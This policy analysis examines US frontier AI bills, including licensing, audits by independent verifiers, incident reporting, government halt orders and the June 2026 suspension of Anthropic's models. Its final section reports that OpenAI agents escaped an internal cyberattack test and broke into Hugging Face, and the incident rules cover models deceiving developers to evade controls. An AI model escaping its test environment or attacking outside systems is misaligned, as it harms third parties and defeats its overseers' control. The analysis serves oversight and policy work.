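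Altman's change of mind is some evidence against the simplest version of the theory. OpenAI was one of the largest developers in 2025, so if approvals mainly protected such companies, he would have had a reason to keep asking for them. He may have thought that delays would hurt OpenAI more than having fewer rivals would help it.

Townhall prefers the White House accord, under which it expects competitors to expose one another's unsafe conduct. Competitors have the expertise to do so, but they could also agree to be lenient with one another.

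### Delay and the lack of an agreed standard

Delaying the release of a useful model can lead to deaths. If a new model would help doctors prevent 1,000 deaths a year, about 250 people would die during a 90-day review whom the model could have helped save. The review would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of an accident that killed a million people by more than one in 4,000. Nobody can measure that chance precisely enough to settle the argument, but the example shows why regulators should take the harm from delay into account.

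Officials may underestimate how much delay hurts people, because the public blames them for the harm a product causes and rarely notices the people it could have helped sooner. A well-designed licensing process can reduce this bias. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in under four months in 1987, and an AI agency could have a similar fast route for models with large medical benefits. Congress could also let a release proceed when a deadline passes, as Gottheimer has proposed.

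S. 5616 would apply to any model that Americans can use, wherever its developer is based, so a Chinese company selling access in the United States would face the same review as OpenAI. The Chinese company could still gain a competitive advantage by reaching customers in other countries first. American officials would also struggle to stop people from downloading model weights published abroad.

The lack of an agreed safety standard is a bigger problem for licensing than for testing, because a tester can report an uncertain result but a licensing official must approve or refuse the license. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, pointed out in its discussion of the 2023 framework that licensing developers first requires defining key elements. If a statute requires only that models be "safe," developers can't know how to qualify, and officials can refuse almost anyone.

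Congress could avoid part of this by licensing companies that have adequate security, testing and incident reporting, much as the 2023 framework proposed. Regulators would then be certifying that a developer was competent to handle risks, not that its next model was harmless. S. 5616's comparison with a baseline is a reasonable starting point for release decisions.

Even if Congress rejects a licensing statute, officials may still decide which models can be available. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch, citing national security. Anthropic disputed the danger and said rival models could do the same thing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) complains that the country had no neutral way to resolve the dispute. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary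 framework for frontier models without publishing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only."

These events weaken the argument that a licensing statute would introduce political discretion where none exists. However, the Center for American Progress often criticizes the administration, and a company's fear of displeasing officials is not the same as a legal ban. A statute could limit political discretion through published criteria, deadlines and appeals, but it would give that discretion legal force if it left "safe" undefined.

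### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that stops speech before publication, and courts treat it with particular suspicion. The objection that licensing is a prior restraint applies most directly to developers that publish their code or weights.

In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an arms-export license to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled the requirement an unconstitutional prior restraint. That ruling isn't a binding precedent because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they could. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

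Model weights are less obviously speech than Bernstein's program, which he wrote and other cryptographers could read. Nobody writes a model's weights or can read them as an argument. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The government could defend a licensing rule on similar grounds if the rule considered only a model's ability to help build weapons, but not if it let officials judge a chatbot's political opinions.

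If a court treated weights as speech, S. 5616 would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a licensing system for speech must have a short deadline, provide a prompt decision by a judge and require the government to justify any ban. S. 5616 allows 90 days for the first review and sends appeals to the commerce secretary, whose department made the decision. Congress could instead require the government to seek a court order within a few weeks and prove the danger to the judge.

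The objection is weaker for models that stay on a developer's servers. Selling access to an agent that can operate a customer's computers looks more like providing a service than publishing a book. Training a model is even less like publishing, so requiring a license to train may be easier to defend than requiring one to publish the weights.

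## Published safety plans and independent audits

Some members of Congress want binding safety rules that don't require developers to get a license. Under their approach, the developer writes its own safety plan, an outside organization checks it, and the government supervises the outside organizations. Financial reporting by public companies in the United States already works similarly. A company prepares its own accounts, an accounting firm it hires audits them, and a federal board inspects the accounting firm.

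Developers know their models best, and officials can't rewrite regulations every few months. The government therefore sets a general standard and leaves the methods to developers, who can change them quickly. This approach also builds on existing practice. Anthropic published a safety plan in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that safety frameworks recur in state and foreign laws, and that state bills mirroring industry practice have passed while more demanding ones have failed. This history makes the approach politically realistic, though a law that only copied industry practice would require little more of the leading developers.

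### Three tiers of developers

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed bill of this kind. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies that have trained or begun training a frontier model by their revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months, including those of their affiliates. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
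|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Any | Any | Model reports and incident reports |
| **Large** | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety plan, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| **Very large** | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) |

Suppose three companies have each trained a frontier model. A startup with $80 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending counts as a large developer, and a company with $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion in AI spending counts as a very large one. A research lab that has spent $3 billion on AI but has only $40 million in revenue doesn't have to write a safety plan, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to count as large.

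The lab's exemption is hard to justify, since a model is no less dangerous when few people pay for it. Some labs put off revenue on purpose. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring and said it would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. The revenue test presumably protects companies that can't afford to comply, but a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor. Congress could drop the revenue test from the large tier.

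The definition of an affiliate has a smaller flaw. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary," so on a literal reading, a startup could leave out the revenue of a parent that owned it directly.

The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This makes sense for the dollar amounts because of inflation, but not for computing, since better training methods can produce equally capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations. The department would have to consider such advances when it reviewed the thresholds, but could not lower the computing threshold in response. Supporters can reply that if officials could lower it, they could extend the law to universities and small companies without a vote in Congress. A statutory minimum, such as 10^25 operations, would limit that risk.

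### What developers must publish and report

A large developer would have a year from enactment, or 90 days from reaching the tier if that is later, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It would then have to follow the plan, which must explain how the developer:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests its models against them
- uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally
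- has outsiders assess the risks and the safeguards
- protects unpublished weights from theft
- responds to safety incidents
- draws on accepted practices, updates the plan and makes its own staff carry it out

The developer would choose the thresholds. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would write minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days of enactment. The plans' effect would depend heavily on how specific those requirements were.

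Each year a large developer would also have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its plan. The auditor would need expertise in frontier model safety but not a license. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay couldn't depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

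Auditing developers against their own safety plans gives them a reason to write vague plans. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that gives novices "meaningful" help with a biological weapon, and another promises to hold back any model that correctly answers more than 60 percent of a fixed set of questions. An auditor can easily tell whether the second developer has broken its promise, but the first can dispute what "meaningful" means. The more precise plan therefore carries the greater legal risk, unless the minimum requirements make every developer use measurable thresholds.

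Developers could also change their plans. The bill requires them to publish a justification for any significant change, but gives them 30 days after the change to do so. A developer could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and not explain the change until weeks later. Requiring the justification before a change takes effect would close that gap, with an exception for changes that make the plan stricter.

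When releasing a new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer, including the research lab, would publish a report covering matters such as the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. But the only risk assessments the bill requires in the report are those made under the developer's safety plan. The lab would not have to write a plan, so its report could list the languages the model supports but omit any discussion of weapons.

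Frontier developers would have 72 hours to tell the under secretary about a critical safety incident. The time runs from when they have enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

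The fourth kind excludes tests designed to provoke deception. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably count as a loss of control, but the bill doesn't define that phrase, and it should. Large developers would also have to summarize the catastrophic risks of their internal use of models, normally every three months.

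Violating these rules could cost up to $1 million a day. A year-long violation could therefore cost up to $365 million, more than 13 times the startup's average annual revenue but only about 5.5 percent of the giant's. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had chosen to receive the reports. In a question-and-answer document on the earlier draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defends shared enforcement because it means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure." A state could still enforce the law under a president who prefers self-policing.

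### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

For very large developers, the bill adds a second check on whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. An IVO would carry out this assessment as follows:

1. The developer gives the IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems.
2. The IVO reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time and recommends corrections.
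3. Within 14 days the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
4. Within another seven days the IVO signs an opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary the main findings and the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Simultaneous delivery is useful because it keeps the developer from suppressing a finished report. The assessments also cover models that a developer uses only internally, which a rule that applied only to released models would miss.

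To get a license, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. The under secretary must revoke the license if the IVO loses its independence, misleads the government, fails to follow its plan or lets its methods become obsolete. The under secretary must also revoke it if a model the IVO verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

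The bill is weakest when an IVO reports a problem that isn't yet an emergency. For example, a giant's IVO might find that its safeguards against biological misuse often fail, and recommend better ones. The giant could reply that it will study the matter, and the IVO could sign an opinion that this response is inadequate. If the giant publishes that opinion on time, it has arguably met its duties, because the bill requires it to describe its response but doesn't clearly require it to make the correction. The under secretary's regulations must address when corrective action is mandatory, but that clause appears among the rules for IVOs and may cover only corrections by IVOs.

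If the danger became imminent, the IVO would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order. Before then, the main pressure on the company would come from publicity and lawsuits. In court, an expert's signed opinion that the safeguards were inadequate would be strong evidence of negligence. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix inadequate safeguards early (Fathom, 2026).

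### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The IVO has to judge whether safeguards are sufficient for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If *B* is the expected value of the benefits, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, a model passes when:

*B* > *p* × *L*

The bill doesn't specify who estimates *B*. A safety plan must include risk thresholds and tests, but it doesn't have to estimate benefits. The IVO would probably have to work from the developer's own forecasts, which the developer has a strong incentive to inflate. The IVO would estimate *p* and *L* using methods that the under secretary had approved as part of its license.

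Nobody can measure *p* with much confidence. Suppose a model offers $20 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Two verifiers could read the same test results and disagree. One who puts the probability at one in 1,000 expects $1 billion in harm and passes the model, while one who puts it at one in 20 expects $50 billion and fails it. The bill would let both hold licenses, and the developer would choose between them.

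Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, the bill's standard would also be too lenient, because it would allow a more useful model to carry more risk, including risk the developer could cheaply reduce. Suppose a model offers $50 billion in benefits and has a 4 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $40 billion, so the model passes. A $100 million safeguard that halved the probability would prevent $20 billion in expected harm, but the developer could leave it out because the benefits already exceed the expected harm. Learned Hand's test for negligence would require the safeguard because it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

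The Food and Drug Administration also weighs benefits against risks when it approves drugs, but it has clinical trials that measure both, usually in the same patients. Many of the people who might die in an AI catastrophe would never have used the model.

In practice, IVOs would probably turn the standard into narrower questions that they can investigate and usefully answer, such as whether an outsider could steal the weights or whether a skilled attacker could get past the safeguards. Congress could help by keeping the overall comparison and also requiring developers to adopt any safeguard that clearly costs less than the harm it would prevent. The probabilities would be no easier to estimate, but as with a duty of care, many cheap safeguards would pass even under very different estimates.

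### The June draft and its successors

Obernolte and Trahan's first version appeared in the frontier title of their June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It weighed benefits and risks in the same way, but one licensed IVO would have checked both whether a developer followed its plan and whether the plan was adequate. A developer counted as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, whatever it spent on AI. The draft gave developers longer to report incidents, 15 days, but covered more of them. Any failure of a model's safeguards counted, which could have included every successful attempt to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

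According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the June draft. Much of the dispute was over its override of state laws, which the sponsors narrowed in July. Reactions to the July bill were better. In a statement that Capitol Releases collected, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill's auditing provisions but asked for further improvements.

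The July bill counts AI spending, so it covers the startup, which had too little revenue for the June draft. But it limits IVO assessments to a much smaller group. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue and $8 billion in AI spending over three years would have needed a licensed IVO under the June draft. The July bill requires only the compliance audit for that developer, so no licensed outsider would judge whether its plan was any good. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, defends the focus on a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

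Trahan's revisions of November 19 address how evaluators are assigned and when developers can be ordered to correct faults. If the government assigned evaluators, developers could no longer shop for the most lenient one. Corrective orders would let the government act on a bad report before an emergency, provided the orders had deadlines and developers could appeal. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The July bill already covers internal use in general, but with a rule aimed at self-improvement, developers and auditors would know what to look for. Her version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so a stronger bill may have less Republican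 support, which it would need in the Senate.

In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another measure, the SAFE AI Act. It has a Republican sponsor, which Trahan's revised bill may lack. But an outline has no binding definitions, and, as with the research lab, a bill's effect can depend on whether two tests are joined by "and" or "or."

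Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes requirements for testing, published safety plans, model reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. If registration means only filing a form, the government would have less power to exclude weak evaluators than under the FRONTIER Act's licensing system.

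According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The table compares the three texts, assuming each invented company's revenue and spending were the same every year.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
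| **Startup** | Exempt | Large | Exempt |
| **Giant** | Large | Very large | Covered |
| **Research lab** | Exempt | Model and incident reports only | Exempt, but only just |
| **Outside checks** | Licensed IVO | Yearly auditor; licensed IVO for very large developers | Registered evaluators |
| **Federal office** | CAISI | New under secretary | Commerce Department |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | No | Yes |

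The lab averages exactly $1 billion a year, and Anthropic's rules would cover it if that average were any higher. An either-or test is better suited to labs that spend heavily and sell little. Anthropic has an interest in how Congress regulates it and its competitors, but its thresholds would cover Anthropic itself, and its draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, protects whistleblowers.

### Independence and the supply of verifiers

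Under the July bill, a very large developer would choose and pay its own IVO. An IVO that wrote harsh reports could lose a client worth millions of dollars. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed. The FRONTIER Act leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the under secretary, who should at least forbid IVOs from selling other services to the developers they assess.

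The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013, about half the factories were randomly assigned auditors instead. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from assignment. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about catastrophic risk. Even so, the experiment supports assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund to which developers contribute.

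Fathom expects a competitive market to solve much of the problem, because the government could revoke the license of any verifier whose work failed in the real world. This would work if failures were frequent enough to show which verifiers were bad. Baker Botts notes that the incidents leading AI labs have recently disclosed involved no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. A lax verifier could keep its license for years because nothing terrible had happened. The under secretary would learn more by ordering a second assessment of the same developer from another verifier, which the bill allows.

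The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. An injured person would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Without some protection, few organizations would risk a billion-dollar claim for an auditing fee. But an IVO that was merely careless would owe no damages, so preventing careless audits would depend mainly on the government's power to revoke licenses.

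Few organizations could currently do these assessments. If six developers counted as very large and each assessment took 15 specialists, IVOs would need 90 people who understood frontier models and had no disqualifying ties to the companies that build them. Many people with that knowledge work for those companies, used to work for them or own their stock. A strict independence rule would therefore reduce the supply of verifiers as the law created demand for them.

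The sponsors have partly planned for this. An IVO could hire specialist subcontractors, who would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report annually on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the under secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on "an engagement."

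That last phrase is too loose, because one small IVO with room for one client would start the compliance period for every developer. A year later, one developer might have hired it while the other five faced fines of up to $1 million a day, even though no IVO was available to them. Congress could instead start the period when IVOs have enough capacity for all developers, or let the under secretary grant extensions.

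The licensing standard could also prove too strict. Before issuing a license, the under secretary must find every part of the IVO's plan adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses have acceptable safeguards. No testing method can ensure that, so an official who read the clause literally could refuse every applicant, and the duty to hire an IVO would never begin. Requiring "reasonable assurance," the phrase financial auditors use, would be more realistic.

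Trahan's office argues that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator." They can pay more and change their methods faster, but the bill's schedule is slow. If Congress passed it in March 2027 and the under secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules, the first license might come in September 2027. Developers would have until September 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until March 2029. Government testers could start sooner, at least where CAISI already has agreements with developers.

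### The new office and the missing whistleblower protection

The under secretary would write rules, license IVOs, review incident reports, order extra assessments and decide disputes over redactions. Yet the bill creates this position only in a definition, which says the commerce secretary will appoint the official. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists no section on the under secretary's staff or budget. Developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them.

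The June draft was much more specific. It gave these duties to CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years, broader power to charge fees, and permission to pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants. Supporters of the July bill can answer that Congress usually provides money in separate spending laws and that H.R. 9363 would fund CAISI. But that bill authorizes only $20 million a year for an office without regulatory power, and nothing requires CAISI to lend its staff to the under secretary. Understaffing would be especially harmful under this model of regulation because it depends on the government being able to tell good verifiers from bad ones.

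The appointment could also face a legal challenge. The president usually nominates under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. Under the Constitution, Congress can let a department head appoint lesser officers only. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed this way could not make final decisions that no superior could review. A rejected IVO might make the same argument against the under secretary. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring Senate confirmation or letting the commerce secretary review the under secretary's decisions.

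ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The criticism is mostly right, though the bill would let anyone, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the under secretary. It creates no channel for reporting a developer that breaks its safety plan without causing one of the four listed incidents, even if the breach lasts for months. The under secretary would have to review developers' incident reports but could ignore those from the public. The bill also doesn't stop a company from firing an employee who makes a report.

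The June draft barred retaliation against employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. An employee who faced retaliation could get the job back, with double back pay, interest, damages and legal costs.

Auditors need employees who will report problems because a company can prepare for an audit. For years the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A private certifier, paid by PIP and working under European rules, visited regularly but missed the fraud. It announced its visits, and PIP's employees hid the evidence before it arrived. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. An AI developer could likewise show its independent verification organization (IVO) the tests it had passed and leave out an earlier version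 of a test that it had failed. An engineer who ran the earlier version would know, and might report it if the law protected her job.

The sponsors may have left the protection out because employment law belongs to a different House committee, Education and Workforce, where Obernolte's separate whistleblower bill has stalled. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act alone, auditors would begin work before the employees who could help them had federal protection. Restoring the June section would avoid this, but the committee might then claim jurisdiction over part of the bill and slow it down.

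## Government power to halt a model

An auditor or employee who learns that a model is about to cause a disaster can report the danger but can't halt the model. Several proposals would let a federal official or a judge halt it. They differ in who decides, what that person must find first, and who reviews the decision.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, the model's release, or its use inside the company if the secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The power applies to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a safety plan.

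An order could also stop short of a full shutdown, for example by closing the model to certain users or letting it run only with a particular safeguard. The procedure has five steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow this.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the secretary can assign to a hearing officer. The secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The decision is due within 30 days of the request.
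3. The provisional order expires after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
4. Before it expires, the secretary can issue a final order with a written finding and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time by making a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

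These deadlines leave the government little time. If a developer asked for a hearing on day 10, the decision might come on day 40, which would leave the secretary five days to issue a final order. If the secretary missed that deadline, the provisional order would lapse, and the secretary could issue another only on materially different facts. The secretary must also lift an order once the danger has passed.

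Court review is much weaker. A judge could hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional, but otherwise could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A developer could therefore lose its main product for 45 days before any judge looked at the evidence, and no judge ever would if the secretary let the provisional order lapse. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) omits this limit on review. A judge reviewing a final order could decide only whether it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Courts applying that standard often accept an agency's view of technical evidence.

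The finding could also rest on little technical work. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the secretary has published methods for making one, and the bill does not require publishing any. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security but can ignore the advice. Congress could require the secretary to publish methods within a year of enactment and to explain in writing any decision to overrule the under secretary.

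Anyone who violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it could pay the penalty and keep selling. The criminal penalty for willful violations, up to 10 years in prison, is probably a better deterrent. A court would also have to order compliance once the attorney general showed that a violation had happened or was about to happen.

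An order would normally cover modified copies of the halted model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded published weights and was working alone.

### Judges, officials or Congress

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and as large as the FRONTIER Act requires. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, a shorter list than the House bill's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called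 the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Requiring a judge's approval before the government halts a model could delay the halt, but the delay would be short if Congress allowed temporary orders like those in ordinary federal lawsuits. A judge can issue such an order within hours, without hearing from the other side, and it can last up to 14 days. Waiting for a hearing could take longer. Suppose an agent is copying itself onto other companies' computers, and the number of computers it controls doubles every 12 hours. If preparing the case and holding a hearing took two days, the agent would control 16 times as many computers by the end. An order to the developer, whether from an official or a judge, would not stop the copies already running elsewhere.

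Senate negotiators had not settled how much power officials would have to block a model's release before their talks stalled. Reuters reported in September that companies would have been able to challenge a blocked release in federal court. A court would therefore have reviewed the decision, as in the FRONTIER Act.

Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to halt a model. According to Broadband Breakfast, the department would write rules within 90 days requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The reporting deadline is far too long for the self-copying agent,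 because the number of copies could double 30 times in 15 days.

The SAFE AI Act outline also includes an emergency authority. Its strength will depend on what the eventual bill requires an official to prove and when it allows a court to intervene.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have Congress itself pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and rules, regardless of the evidence about any one model. The pause wouldn't depend on officials noticing a danger in time, and an official couldn't use it to single out a disliked company. But it would also stop harmless projects, and the president could prolong it by leaving the department unstaffed. The case for the pause rests on the claim that advanced development as a whole is too dangerous to continue under present conditions, which is a much broader claim than that one model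 is about to cause a disaster.

| | Who decides | What they must find | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Review after a final order |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of the same size | Decide first |
| **Senate talks** | Government, details unsettled | Model is unsafe | Hear the company's challenge |
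| **Sanders-Casar bill** | Congress | Nothing about an individual model | Hear challenges to the law |

### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

The government has shown it can take a frontier model off the market without a new statute. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

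The legal basis was export control law, which restricts sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which explains how the directive could reach users in California. But applying these rules to a chatbot was open to dispute. Customers who query a model don't receive its weights, and Commerce had long advised companies that letting someone use software on a remote server is generally not an export of that software.

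The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. It said that the method had revealed only minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. The US government had helped test those safeguards before the launch. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but the government gave the public little evidence to check the company's account.

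Anthropic complied but objected that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026). CNA reported that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. It began ten days after Trump signed the executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce's main export control statute, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. If the directive relied on that statute, Anthropic could have argued little in court except that the directive violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's authority. Section 8 would give a developer more protection, because the secretary would have to explain the order and hold a hearing on request.

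But section 8 would not have guaranteed a quicker or fairer result. A three-week suspension fits within a 45-day provisional order, so no judge would have had to review the evidence. Even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first day, the decision might have come after the suspension ended.

Section 8 would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any attempt to bypass it. The clause applies only when officials rely on that ground "in whole or in substantial part." Had this been law in June, when the apparent concern was a weakness in a model's safeguards, the government could have described the weakness as a security problem short of a catastrophe and still used export controls. The government would therefore face more checks when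 it claimed a catastrophic risk than when it claimed a smaller one.

Congress could close this gap by applying the clause to any order that withdraws a model from use for safety or security reasons. The clause would need an exception for criminal investigations, so that a developer couldn't use it to stop the FBI from seizing servers used in an attack. Anthropic's draft would bar all other federal agencies and officers from suspending a model, apparently for any reason. The company has an obvious interest in that rule after June, but so does every other developer.

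### Analysis: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its agents could attack computer systems. Some of the agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack, which lasted from July 11 to 13. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and disclosed this the next day. It had not released the model involved.

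None of the bills was law at the time, so any account of how they would have applied is an interpretation. A court could read some of their wording differently.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under the FRONTIER Act as a loss of control, if the model exceeded the computing threshold. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but a developer's controls are meant to keep agents from attacking outside companies. OpenAI could have argued that the agents did what it had told them to do, only to the wrong target. An incident during a test should still count, because the bill excludes tests designed to provoke deception from its separate category of deceptive models but has no such exclusion for loss of control.

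If the 72-hour reporting period began on July 20, when OpenAI identified its agents' role, the report would have been due on July 23. OpenAI had told the public by July 21, so the reporting rule would have made little difference to the timing. The longer delay was the week before OpenAI recognized its agents' role, and only better monitoring could have shortened it.

The break-in did far less harm than the catastrophic threshold requires. It caused no known deaths or serious injuries, and Baker Botts noted that none of the AI companies' recent incidents caused more than $1 billion in damage. Damage to data could count toward the $1 billion because the bill includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price could not.

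But Section 8 depends on the risk of harm, so the secretary would not have had to wait for $1 billion in damage. The agents' conduct matched two kinds the bill lists, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, but its scale was too small. The secretary could have argued that tampering with Hugging Face's files could spread damage widely because many companies download models from the site. That argument might have supported a provisional order while the agents were active, but the attack had been over for a week by the time OpenAI knew they were responsible. The secretary would then have needed evidence that a similar test was about to cause a catastrophe, and a final order would have been hard to justify.

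Rules triggered by release would not have covered the incident. The testing duties in Gottheimer's bill and Mark Warner's July bill apply only when a developer is preparing a release, and OpenAI had not reached that stage. The FRONTIER Act's model reports have the same limit, because its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. The Act's incident reports and halt orders do cover models that a developer uses only internally.

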